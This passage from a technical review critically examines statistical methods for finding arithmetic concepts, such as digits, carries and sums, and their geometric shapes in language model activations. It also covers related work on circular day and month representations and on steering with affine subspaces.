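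Some of the 108 concepts are quantities used in the methods taught at school, such as the digits of the operands, carries, partial products and column sums. Others are simple properties, such as whether an operand is zero or which operand is larger. The joint concepts combine two or three of these. For 23 × 17, the units digits are 3 and 7, so their joint concept has the value 37.

The centroid test uses only the grouping of the problems, not the numbers attached to the groups, so some of the concepts amount to the same test. In multiplication, the product of the two units digits, the units column sum and the units running sum all give the same grouping. Pairing the units carry with either the units column sum or the units digit of the answer also gives this grouping. For 3 × 7, for example, the carry 2 and the answer digit 1 together give the product 21. For addition problems, the parity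 of the answer gives the same grouping as whether the operands have the same parity.

### What the pass rate counts

Kumar and colleagues call each combination of a concept, a layer and a model a cell. In each cell, they drop every value with fewer than 30 correctly answered problems. If at least two values remain, they run the centroid test with 1,000 shuffles, using the 99th percentile as the threshold for each direction. A cell passes if they accept at least one direction. They also repeat the analysis with rescaled activations and with the output vector of the answer token removed, but the counts here are for unaltered activations.

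Kumar and colleagues report that 89 per cent of the cells passed (1,445 of 1,620). However, 155 of the other 175 were never tested, because they had fewer than two values with 30 problems. Of the 1,465 cells that were tested, 98.6 per cent passed and 20 failed.

We can't infer anything about the models from the untested cells. One untested concept, whether both operands are zero, is true of only one problem. The joint concept of the two units digits and the tens digit of the answer has 1,000 values, with at most ten problems each. The multiplication tests also exclude the product itself, because only 0 is the product of 30 or more pairs of operands.

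The minimum also removes values from some of the remaining concepts. Sums below 29 and above 169 can each arise in fewer than 30 ways, so the test includes at most 141 of the 199 possible sums. Kumar and colleagues tried minimums of 20 and 50 on the main concepts that lose values, and all the affected cells still passed.

Kumar and colleagues flag some rare properties that split the problems into very unequal groups, but keep them in the test. For instance, the first operand is zero in only 100 of the 10,000 addition problems. Unequal groups make the test sensitive to differences in spread, so passing it is weaker evidence of a difference in means for these concepts.

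If the models encoded none of the concepts, about 15 of the 1,465 tested cells would pass at a 1 per cent error rate. Chance can't explain the 1,445 that did pass, and probably few of those individual passes are false. A cell with no effect fails 99 per cent of the time, so the 20 failures suggest that there were only about 20 such cells, which would produce 0.2 false passes on average.

This calculation assumes that the 1 per cent error rate is accurate, although the repeated operands violate the exchangeability that shuffling requires. The null hypothesis, that the activation is unrelated to the label, is also very easy to reject, because the activation at the equals sign depends on both operands and all 108 concepts are functions of the operands. Arbitrary functions of the operands might therefore pass too, and testing this requires a control with arbitrary labels.

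### Passes that are not independent

Kumar and colleagues do not test their totals for significance, because the cells are not independent. The dependence leaves the expected number of chance passes at about 15 but makes the number more variable. Its standard deviation would be 3.8 if the cells were independent and 8.5 if all five layers of a concept always passed or failed together. Concepts with identical groupings would raise it further.

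A researcher could validly test the total by shuffling which problem each activation belongs to, using the same shuffle for every concept and layer of a model, and counting the passes. Sharing the shuffle would preserve all the relations among concepts and layers. With 1,445 passes and about 15 expected, the result would hardly be in doubt, so omitting the test loses little.

More seriously, the pass rate depends on the list of concepts. In multiplication, the product of the units digits counts five times because it appears under five names. Adding more synonyms would change the percentage even if the models stayed the same.

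### Passing before the model has the sum

Kumar and colleagues single out six core concepts for each task. For addition, they are the two operands, the sum, its units and tens digits, and the units carry. Of the 180 core cells, 179 passed the permutation test, and the one that failed was in Pythia's addition. The sum and its units digit therefore passed at every layer tested in Llama, including layers 4, 8 and 16.

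This is before Llama seems to compute the sum. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied the same model at the same position, using plain additions and questions such as which month is six months after August. At each layer, they searched for a subspace where swapping in the contents from another prompt changes the output as if one of the operands had changed. The number to be added reached the final position at layer 15, and the feed-forward part of layer 18 combined it with the other operand. They could find a subspace for the result only after this step.

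The sum can pass earlier because grouping problems by their sum also groups them by their operands. Problems with a sum of 160 have larger operands than problems with a sum of 40. If the activation holds each operand separately, the centroids for different sums will generally differ even if the model hasn't added the operands. The same applies to the carry, since problems with a carry have larger units digits.

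The units digit of the sum is harder to explain this way. Suppose the activation is $f(a)+g(b)$, with one vector for each operand. Grouping all 10,000 problems by the units digit of their sum gives ten groups of 1,000, and each value of either operand appears exactly ten times in each group. The average of $f(a)$ is therefore the same in every group, and so is the average of $g(b)$. The ten centroids coincide, so the test would detect no difference between them.

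Llama answered all but 37 of the additions correctly, so its data are very close to this balanced case. If the units digit of the answer passes the permutation test at layer 4, the activation almost certainly contains information that depends on both operands jointly. This information may be weak, because the test can be passed when only about a thousandth of the total variance is between the groups. It also might not represent a sum or contribute to the answer. When Mamidanna and colleagues blocked communication between tokens for nearly half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and then allowed it for only two, the model still solved 77 per cent of the two-number additions it normally gets right.

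Multiplication has no such balance, because requiring a single-token answer excludes most pairs of large operands. In addition, 199 problems have at least one operand equal to zero, so their answers all end in 0. The units digit of a product could pass the permutation test just because the activation differs when an operand is zero.

### Ranks near the maximum

The median rank of the accepted subspaces is nine, but some ranks are much higher, up to 199, which raises the mean to 18.3. A concept with ten values, such as a digit, can have a rank of at most nine, so a digit with rank nine passed the permutation test in every possible direction. This gives no sign that the model arranges the digits in fewer dimensions, such as the two needed for a circle.

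A rank of 199 requires a concept with at least 200 values. Of the remaining concepts, only the combination of the two tens digits and the units carry in addition has that many, along with an equivalent combination that uses the answer's tens digit instead of the carry. Each has $10\times10\times2=200$ values, so 199 is again the maximum rank. If the model added one vector for each tens digit and one for the carry, the centroids would span only 19 dimensions.

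The high rank doesn't show that the other 180 directions are real, because the rank rule gets easier to pass with every real direction that passes it. Suppose noise has equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions, and 100 of the 199 directions are real but account for little of the total variance. By the random-matrix result that Dobriban and Owen use, the 99 squared singular values due to noise would range from about 0.7 to 1.3 times the average noise level, while the 199 shuffled values would range from about 0.6 to 1.5 times that level.

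The rule compares each value with the shuffled value at the same position in the order. The largest noise value, 1.3, is in position 101, where the shuffled value is about 1. The smallest, 0.7, is in position 199, where the shuffled value is about 0.6. All 99 spurious directions would therefore pass, and the reported rank would be 199 instead of 100. Real activations don't have equal variance in all directions, so these numbers only illustrate how large the error can be.

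### Checking accuracy inside the subspace

Kumar and colleagues call a passing cell "decodable", by which they mean that its centroids vary more than chance, not that it gives accurate predictions on new problems. A cell can meet one of these criteria and completely fail the other. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and examined the input vectors for the numbers 0 to 999. They measured how strongly each set of vectors repeats with a period of ten. This strength is the variance between the centroids of the ten final digits, multiplied by a constant.

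The pattern was stronger in an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, than in a transformer, the architecture of current language models. But linear probes for the final digit did no better than chance on the LSTM, while on the transformer they scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the LSTM, the centroids for the final digits differed along directions in which numbers with the same final digit also varied widely. Fu and colleagues prove that the variance between centroids can be arbitrarily large even when no linear classifier does appreciably better than chance.

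To check for this, Kumar and colleagues run a linear discriminant analysis inside each accepted subspace. They confirm a direction only if it passes a second permutation test and meets a criterion based on the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier gives each held-out problem the label of the most similar training problem, and five-fold cross-validation holds out each fifth of the problems in turn. The result does not change the subspace or the verdict on the cell.

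This check is weaker than it sounds, because the held-out problems were also used to choose the subspace. Even if the labels were random, the problems would cluster by label inside that subspace, as in the earlier example with ten random labels, and a nearest-neighbour classifier would score far above 10 per cent.

The permutation test inside the subspace has the same fault, because the subspace was estimated using the real labels and not the shuffled ones. Estimating the subspace on separate problems, as Naowarat and colleagues do, would fix both.

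### Variance outside the subspace

Another check asks whether the variance outside a concept's subspace looks like noise. Even if the leftover activations had the same true variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, their sample variances would differ by chance. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes how widely they spread when there are many dimensions and many inputs. The largest should be close to

$$\lambda_{\text{MP}}=\sigma^2\left(1+\sqrt\gamma\right)^2,$$

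where $\gamma$ is the number of leftover dimensions divided by the number of inputs. This value is called the Marchenko-Pastur edge. For GPT-J's 8,415 additions and a subspace of rank nine, $\gamma$ is about 0.49, so noise alone would give a largest variance of about 2.9 times the average.

In the addition cells, the largest leftover variance averaged six to eight times the edge, depending on the model, and reached 27 times the edge in one Llama cell. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the activations contain structure outside the subspace of the concept being tested.

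For multiplication, they report the ratios but draw no conclusion from them. The 2,751 problems that GPT-J answered correctly give a $\gamma$ of about 1.5, and Kumar and colleagues consider the edge usable only when $\gamma$ is below 0.7. Because there are fewer problems than dimensions, about a third of the sample variances are exactly zero, whatever the true variances are, and the edge rises to 4.9 times the average. The law still applies in this case, and Dobriban and Owen explain that it puts a share $1-1/\gamma$ of the variances at zero and spreads the rest over the usual range. The formula therefore remains valid above 0.7, and the limit reflects caution about the approximation.

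A more basic weakness of the comparison, which also affects addition, is that the law as used here assumes noise has equal variance in every direction. If the variances differ, a more general version of the law gives a different edge, and a ratio above one may show only that the variances are unequal.

It is also unclear what counts as noise, because the model is deterministic at this point and gives the same activation whenever it processes 23+17=. All the leftover variance is therefore some function of the two operands. Removing the subspace for the units digit of the answer, for example, may leave most of what the model represents about the tens digits, so we should expect the check to find something.

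### Overlap between concepts

Kumar and colleagues then ask whether different concepts occupy different subspaces. They compare subspaces by principal angles, which generalize the angle between two lines. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. Its cosine is the largest singular value of $B_1^\top B_2$, where the columns of $B_1$ and $B_2$ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. If the smallest angle is 0°, the subspaces share a direction, and if it is 90°, they are orthogonal.

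Random subspaces of low rank are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. In a space of about 4,000 dimensions, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found an average principal angle of 88.7° between them. The smallest angle is lower and depends on the rank. The limiting formula that Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derives implies that for two random subspaces of rank $r$ in $d$ dimensions, it is close to the $\theta$ that satisfies

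$$\cos^2\theta=4\,\frac rd\left(1-\frac rd\right).$$

With $d=4{,}096$, this gives about 85° for rank 9 and 65° for rank 199. With a fixed cutoff for all concepts, high rank would therefore be mistaken for overlap.

To allow for rank, Kumar and colleagues draw 1,000 pairs of random subspaces with the same ranks as the two concepts. They count the concepts as overlapping, or "superposed", if the smallest angle between them is more than 10° below the fifth percentile of the random angles. They also correct for the number of concept pairs tested. By this standard, most pairs of concepts overlap.

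| Model and task | Problems answered correctly | Largest leftover variance relative to the edge (mean) | Overlapping pairs of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, addition | 8,415 | 6.0 | 80.8% |
| Llama, addition | 9,963 | 7.8 | 78.2% |
| Pythia, addition | 7,718 | 6.9 | 81.5% |
| GPT-J, multiplication | 2,751 | 10.0 | 89.7% |
| Llama, multiplication | 2,927 | 8.9 | 90.7% |
| Pythia, multiplication | 2,757 | 10.8 | 90.9% |

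Two concepts can meet this standard while sharing very little. At rank nine, the cutoff is roughly 75°, or a cosine of about 0.26. One pair of directions within that angle is enough, even if the other eight directions of each concept are orthogonal to the other subspace.

Some overlap also follows from the arithmetic alone, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Concepts that group the inputs identically have identical subspaces. In multiplication, each centroid for the units digit of the answer is a weighted average of centroids for the product of the units digits, so the subspace for the answer's units digit lies almost entirely inside the subspace for that product. These pairs would overlap in any model that passed the test.

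Unequal variance could produce overlap even between unrelated concepts. Suppose one direction holds a tenth of the total variance, the rest is spread evenly, and the activations are sorted into ten groups at random. The group centroids will span a nine-dimensional subspace containing a direction about 45° from the dominant one, because chance differences between centroids are largest along the dominant direction. A second, independent random grouping will give another such subspace, and the smallest angle between the two will be about 60°, well below the cutoff of 75°, even though both sets of labels are meaningless. Random subspaces drawn evenly from all directions don't reproduce this effect.

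Another result from Kumar and colleagues suggests that dominant directions do matter here. They measured the distance between every pair of activations before and after projecting the activations onto a concept's subspace. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances differed from 1 by a median of 0.00015, which they take as evidence that the projection preserves the order of the distances.

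But GPT-J's additions have about 35 million pairwise distances. A subspace of about nine dimensions can preserve their order this well only if it contains nearly all the variation in distance. If two concepts at the same layer both have such subspaces, the subspaces must share the directions that dominate the distances. Much of the reported overlap could therefore come from a few high-variance directions that appear in almost every concept's subspace, rather than from specific relations between concepts.

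Random directions drawn from the covariance of the activations favour the same high-variance directions, but *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) warns that this remedy fails in models such as Llama and Qwen, where a few coordinates take extreme values. Nearly all the random directions then align with those coordinates and appear to lie inside any subspace that includes them. The paper recommends first dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, estimated without the tokens that cause the extreme values, and then recomputing both the concept directions and the random ones.

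## Arithmetic concepts: shape, ownership and use

If a concept passes the permutation test, its group means differ along at least one direction. The test doesn't show how those means are arranged relative to one another, whether the pattern belongs to the concept being tested or to a related one, or whether the model's output depends on that pattern. Days of the week are easier to start with than digits because their pattern is visible in two dimensions.

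### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that a single direction can't represent. Any two unrelated one-dimensional features can be combined into a two-dimensional one, so they needed a criterion that excludes such combinations. They call a feature $f$ reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, in one of two ways. The parts may be statistically independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$, as the latitude and longitude of places might be. Or the feature may be a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

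A circle is irreducible. Knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to two values, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. No straight line contains a large share of the circle's points either.

Real activations seldom meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes:

$$S(f)=\min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b),\qquad M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,c}\;P\!\left(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\right).$$

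The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that can fit inside a thin band, with $\epsilon=0.1$. An irreducible feature has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

They applied both measures to 1,000 groups of directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from GPT-2 without labels. Days, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by the product $S(1-M_\epsilon)$, but another way of combining the measures moved months down to 105th. The researchers also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

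For days in GPT-2, $S$ was 0.95 bits and $M_\epsilon$ was 0.475. A clean circle would give a lower $M_\epsilon$, because the thin band it measures covers at most two corners of a regular heptagon, or 29 per cent of the points if all days are equally common. The value is probably higher because the points also vary in strength. Engels and colleagues describe the full structure as closer to a cone, with weakly active days near the centre.

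A circle fits in a linear subspace because it lies in a plane. Number the days $v=0,\dots,6$ and suppose that their centroids are

$$\mu_v=\bar\mu+r\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi v}{7}\,q_1+\sin\tfrac{2\pi v}{7}\,q_2\right),$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors. With equal group sizes, the centroid matrix has two squared singular values of $r^2/2$ and no others, so an ideal permutation test reports rank 2. A linear probe can read every day from these two dimensions. If its score for day $k$ is the dot product with that day's direction from the centre, the correct day scores $r$ and no other day scores more than $0.62r$.

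A single direction can't preserve the pattern. Along $q_1$, days 1 and 6 coincide because both project to $0.62r$. Other directions in the plane can separate all seven days, but none puts them in calendar order with equal spacing. Engels and colleagues say their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. The circles therefore satisfy Lee and colleagues' proposed definition.

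The calendar order is unlikely to be due to chance. Seven points have 360 possible cyclic orders if we ignore starting point and direction, so randomly shuffled day names would fall in calendar order with probability 1/360. Twelve months have about 20 million possible orders.

But the order alone doesn't show that a model calculates with the circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace such circles to the training text, where how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. If the similarity of two month vectors also depends only on that interval, the principal directions of the twelve vectors are sines and cosines of the month number, and a leading pair with a period of twelve places the months on a circle.

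### What a model does with the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so having a circle isn't enough to solve the task.

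They then trained a probe that maps the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they set the two circle coordinates to Thursday's and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this moved the output towards the new answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a Thursday prompt, and usually more than copying the top five principal components. The rest of the activation was the same for every prompt, so the circle coordinates alone were enough to specify the new day at that token.

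The plane the sparse autoencoder found at layer 8 of Mistral also worked, although it had not been fitted to these questions. After an intervention with a circle in that plane, the new answer's logit was on average 2.0 higher than the old answer's, compared with 2.6 higher for the trained probe. At layer 6, the new answer's logit was still 2.3 higher with the autoencoder's plane, but the two logits were about equal with the probe from layer 8.

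These experiments show that the model reads the day from the circle, but not that it adds two days by moving two steps around it. Feucht and colleagues found a different procedure in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation for this question into a plain addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. They could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the final token before layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had formed the sum.

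Researchers also disagree about whether the circle of days is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. They concluded that the circle reflects continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but argue that the days are seven separate states. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

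Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation halfway to the next day and asked the model to complete a sentence with an hour. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length along a direction outside the circle, computed from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The time of day is therefore mostly stored outside the circle, and the small shifts around the circle seem to have no effect on predicted times. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days moved the activation inwards along one day's radius, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either.

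A centroid-based test of the days of the week has only seven points, and the curve through them is an interpolation that needs separate evidence. One way to get that evidence is *manifold steering*, which moves activations along the fitted curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that behaviour changes smoothly under this intervention. Gupta and colleagues find that the smoothness depends on intervening near the output. When they moved the activation at layer 2 instead, the output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days.

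### Subspaces with an offset

The centroid test subtracts the overall mean before it looks for directions, so it discards where in activation space a concept's values lie. Work from 2026 on concepts with many values restores that information by using affine subspaces. An affine subspace has the form

$$\{Lq+b \mid q\in\mathbb{R}^k\},$$

where the columns of $L$ are $k$ orthonormal directions and $b$ is an offset. A linear subspace is the special case in which $b$ is zero. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* proposes this form for concepts such as animals, which have many values and no obvious order, and tests it by drawing points from the subspace to steer a model.

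In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to compare ten methods on six concepts and four models. They mixed each sampled point into the activation while the model answered an unrelated request. They then used another language model to judge whether the answer mentioned the concept, read fluently and followed the request, and to rate how varied the mentions were. A subspace for animals should produce many kinds of animal and nothing else. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

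One of their methods is close to the centroid test. It stacks the differences between every pair of centroids and takes the SVD. For $V$ values,

$$\sum_{i<j}(\mu_i-\mu_j)(\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top=V\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^\top,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the plain average of the centroids. With equal group sizes, the directions are therefore the same as those of the centroid matrix. Combined with an offset, they scored 1.59 on Gemma 3 1B, the highest of any method. The other affine methods scored 1.54 to 1.58, and the two methods that use a single direction scored 1.04 and 0.68.

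Appapogu and colleagues conclude that a single direction captures such concepts poorly, but much of the difference between their single-direction and affine methods seems to come from the offset. The single-direction methods lacked one, and the affine methods' scores changed little between rank 1 and rank 16. Points scattered in all directions around the concept's mean, with no learned directions, scored 1.39 on Gemma 3 1B but did much worse on the other three models, so the learned directions matter there.

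For days of the week, they also tried a closed curve through the centroids. It beat every other method on Gemma 3 27B, but on Llama 3.1 8B it scored 1.71, below all five affine methods and below the 1.86 from simply asking the model to mention a day. Knowing that the days form a circle is therefore only sometimes useful for steering.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) describe activation space as many regions, each with its own centroid and directions of variation. They learn these regions without concept labels and do not assume that each concept has one subspace.

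### Comparing named shapes

Digits are harder to plot than days, because the subspace for a digit usually has nine dimensions. Kumar and colleagues ask which of several named shapes best describes the activations inside it. They write each activation in the coordinates of the concept's subspace, $z_n=B^\top(x_n-\bar\mu)$, where the columns of $B$ are the directions that passed the permutation test. A shape is a list of features $\phi_k(v)$ of the concept value $v$, and the model of the data is

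$$z_n=W^\top\phi_k(y_n)+\epsilon_n,\qquad \epsilon_n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{y_n}^2 I),\qquad W_{ij}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\alpha).$$

Here $y_n$ is the concept value of problem $n$. The weights $W$ rotate, stretch or flatten the shape, and each value has its own noise variance. For example, a circle with period 10 has the features $\cos(2\pi v/10)$ and $\sin(2\pi v/10)$, which space the digits evenly around the circle, with 9 next to 0.

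A shape with more features always fits at least as well if the weights are free to take their best values. To correct for this, Kumar and colleagues average the likelihood over all weights that the prior allows. The result is the marginal likelihood, or evidence:

$$\log Z_k=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\log\mathcal{N}\!\left(Z_{:,j};\,0,\;\alpha\Phi_k\Phi_k^\top+D\right).$$

Column $Z_{:,j}$ holds the $j$th coordinate of every problem, $\Phi_k$ holds the problems' features, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. An unneeded feature lowers the evidence because it spreads prior probability over data that did not occur.

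The baseline is a cubic polynomial in the value, which can follow a smooth trend but has no periodic part. The evidence gap $g$ is the log evidence of the best named shape minus that of the baseline. Kumar and colleagues select a shape if $g$ is at least 5 nats, meaning the data are at least about 150 times as probable under the shape as under the cubic. For concepts with six or fewer values, they require 10 nats. The fitted shape must also have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the concept values.

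They fitted shapes in 1,457 cells, counting each of three versions of the activations separately. In the table, $s$ is the value rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of variance that a shape could explain if the ten digits had no order and their centroids were equally far apart.

| Shape | Features besides the constant | Cells with the highest evidence | Share explained for ten equidistant centroids |
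|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon | a helix plus $s\cos\omega v$ and $s\sin\omega v$ | 1,208 | 5/9 |
| Torus | two circles with different periods | 230 | 4/9 |
| Cubic baseline | $s, s^2, s^3$ | 13 | 3/9 |
| Open helix | one circle plus $s$ | 2 | 3/9 |
| Concentric | a circle with a fixed drift in radius | 0 | 3/9 |
| Circle | $\cos\omega v$, $\sin\omega v$ | 4 | 2/9 |
| Line | $s$ | 0 | 1/9 |

In 338 cells, the best shape also beat the runner-up by the required margin and passed checks on stability and held-out error. In all 338, that shape was a ribbon or a torus.

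Kumar and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of the numbers. As an operand goes from 0 to 99, its units digit repeats, so a helix, which circles while advancing along a line, describes it naturally. A ribbon is a helix whose radius changes with the value. The units digit alone only repeats, and a torus can combine two of its periods, such as 10 and 5.

The last column suggests a less interesting explanation. Equidistant centroids contain no order, yet the ribbon explains more of their variance than any other candidate because it has the most features. With 8,415 problems, the penalty for extra features is small. A feature that explains a thousandth of the noise variance along one coordinate raises the log likelihood by about 4 nats, roughly enough to offset its penalty. If the variance between the centroids were a tenth of the noise variance along each of nine coordinates, the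 ribbon would beat the cubic by several hundred nats, far more than the 5-nat threshold, even if the digits were in no order.

The number of features doesn't fully explain the results, because the torus beat the ribbon in 230 cells with one feature fewer. For their strictest grade of evidence, Kumar and colleagues also compare each result with 10,000 permutations of the values. This addresses the objection if each permutation relabels whole groups, so that all the 3s become 7s. Shuffling labels among individual problems would not address it, because that would destroy the centroids as well as their order. Their description could mean either.

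*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) is an earlier study of the same three models with a clearer control. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the activations for operands with a generalized helix, which has one linear feature and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They then replaced the activation at an operand's token with its fitted value and measured how far this restored the correct answer in GPT-J. The helix raised the answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation, 6.1 for the same number of principal components and 3.1 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the operands in random order had no causal effect, so numerical order matters, not just the number of features.

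The helix did worse than principal components on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it leaves out something that the model uses.

Kumar and colleagues present their ribbons and tori as a refinement of this helix, but the helix among their candidates has only one period. They did not include the four-period helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark, so a ribbon that outperforms their one-period helix might still do worse than the four-period one.

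### Which concept the shape belongs to

A shape found for one concept may come from another concept that the model also represents. For example, in 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer is 1 because 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape found for the answer's last digit may come from the product of the factors' last digits.

Kumar and colleagues test for this by removing related concepts. Before the experiments, they listed the related concepts for 46 of their 108 concepts. For the units digit of a product, these are both operands, their units digits, the product of those digits and the carry. They combine the subspaces of all the related concepts into one basis $R$ and subtract whatever lies in its span, which changes the coordinates of problem $n$ to

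$$z_n^\perp=z_n-B^\top RR^\top(x_n-\bar\mu).$$

They then refit the shapes, keeping the noise variances and periods from the original fit, and compute a new evidence gap $g^\perp$. If $\Delta=g-g^\perp$ is negative, removing the related concepts has made the shape stand out more from the cubic, and they call the shape "owned". Otherwise they call it "inherited".

We can predict the verdict in this example almost without data. The centroids for the last digits are weighted averages of the centroids for the products of the units digits, so removing the subspace for the products removes almost everything that separates the last digits. The shape disappears, $\Delta$ is positive, and the verdict is "inherited". For this concept, 30 cells received a verdict, and Kumar and colleagues got "inherited" in all of them.

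Of 1,330 verdicts in total, 253 (19 per cent) were "owned" and 1,077 (81 per cent) were "inherited".

| Kind of concept | "Owned" verdicts | Share "owned" | Met all four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, minimum and difference of the operands | 108 of 252 | 43% | 10 |
| Sum of the operands | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 |
| Running sums | 49 of 180 | 27% | 7 |
| Operands | 25 of 124 | 20% | 17 |
| Column sums | 30 of 151 | 20% | 7 |
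| Digits of the operands | 33 of 298 | 11% | 2 |
| Partial products | 5 of 98 | 5% | 3 |
| Digits of the answer | 0 of 129 | 0% | 0 |
| Carries | 0 of 88 | 0% | 0 |

Many of these verdicts reveal little about the models, because they follow from arithmetic. According to the published lists, 16 of the 46 concepts have a related concept that determines them completely. For example, the product of the units digits determines the carry in multiplication. Completely removing those related concepts would make the shapes of all 16 disappear in any model.

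For a digit of an operand, such as the units digit of 23, the only related concept is the operand itself. The operand determines the digit, so removing the operand completely should never leave an "owned" shape. Yet 33 of the 298 verdicts for these digits are "owned", so the removal must have been incomplete in those cells. One cause could be the rule that drops values with fewer than 30 problems. In multiplication, many large operands fall below that minimum, so their centroids do not enter the subspace that Kumar and colleagues remove. Another cause could be directions that failed the permutation test.

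The rule also counts a tie as inheritance. If the related concepts occupy directions orthogonal to the concept's subspace, removing them changes nothing and $\Delta$ is exactly zero. The rule then labels the clearest case of a separate representation "inherited". This did not affect the totals, because there were no exact ties, and $\Delta$ was within 5 nats of zero for only four verdicts.

A bigger problem is that a shape counts as inherited whenever its evidence gap falls, even if the remaining shape would still pass the threshold easily. Among the core concepts with an "inherited" verdict, the removal took away 89 per cent of the variance on average. If the other 11 per cent had exactly the same shape as before, the evidence for the shape would fall to about 11 per cent of its original value, because the noise variances stay fixed. A gap of 10,000 nats would fall to about 1,100, and the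 verdict would be "inherited".

An "owned" verdict therefore requires the evidence to rise while most of the variance disappears. This happened for the sum of the tens digits in GPT-J addition at layer 20. Removing the two tens digits took away 70 per cent of the variance, but the gap rose from 29,580 to 55,758 nats. The removed part must have favoured the cubic, either alone or in combination with the part that remained, as a smooth trend from small to large sums would. The remaining part wound around twice as the sum increased, and a ribbon fits that shape much better than a cubic does.

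Sums of related concepts cause a different problem. If the model stores the two operands separately and has not added them, "inherited" is a reasonable verdict for a shape found for their sum. But suppose that the model has added the operands, discarded them, and stored only the total along one direction $u$:

$$h=(a+b)\,u+\text{noise}.$$

Averaging over all second operands gives a centroid of $(a+49.5)\,u$ for each first operand $a$. The operand's subspace is therefore the direction $u$, which also holds the sum. Removing the operand subspaces would delete the sum, and any shape found for the sum would count as inherited from operands that the model no longer stores. The rule can't distinguish a model that represents the sum itself from one that adds separate representations of the operands.

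Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the removal can delete the concept's own directions, and that an incomplete list of related concepts can produce a false "owned" verdict. The 81 per cent is best read as the share of cells in which the evidence gap fell. A more informative rule would distinguish whether the shape disappears, weakens or becomes clearer.

### Removing a subspace from the computation

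The last stage changes the activation at the equals sign and observes the answer. For a subspace with orthonormal basis $P$, ablation and patching are

$$h\mapsto h-PP^\top(h-\bar h)\qquad\text{and}\qquad h\mapsto h+PP^\top(\tilde h-h).$$

Ablation replaces the part of $h$ inside the subspace with its average, and patching replaces it with the corresponding part of another problem's activation, $\tilde h$. Kumar and colleagues apply both interventions to the concept's full subspace and to the directions inside it (at most five) that the fitted shape occupies.

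Ablating the full subspace lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points over the 1,330 cells. Ablating only the shape's directions lowered it by 7.7 points, 61 per cent as much. The effect depended strongly on the layer. For the core concepts in GPT-J addition, ablating the full subspace lowered accuracy by 1.9 points at layer 4 and 53.0 at layer 14.

In Llama addition, ablation had no effect on accuracy at layers 4 and 8 but lowered it by 28.3 points at layer 16. The sum and its units digit had passed the permutation test at all three layers. The activation at layers 4 and 8 therefore contained statistically clear information about the answer that the model did not need, because later layers could still retrieve the operands from the operand tokens.

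The accuracy figures have no control subtracted. To compare with random subspaces, Kumar and colleagues take the change in the correct answer's logit and subtract the average change from ablating five random subspaces of the same rank. For the core concepts, this difference averaged −0.85 for the full subspace and −0.55 for the shape's directions. They call a cell causally active if the difference for the shape's directions is at least 0.5 in absolute value.

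By this standard, 41 per cent of the cells with an "owned" shape were causally active, compared with 42 per cent of those with an "inherited" shape, so ownership is almost unrelated to use.

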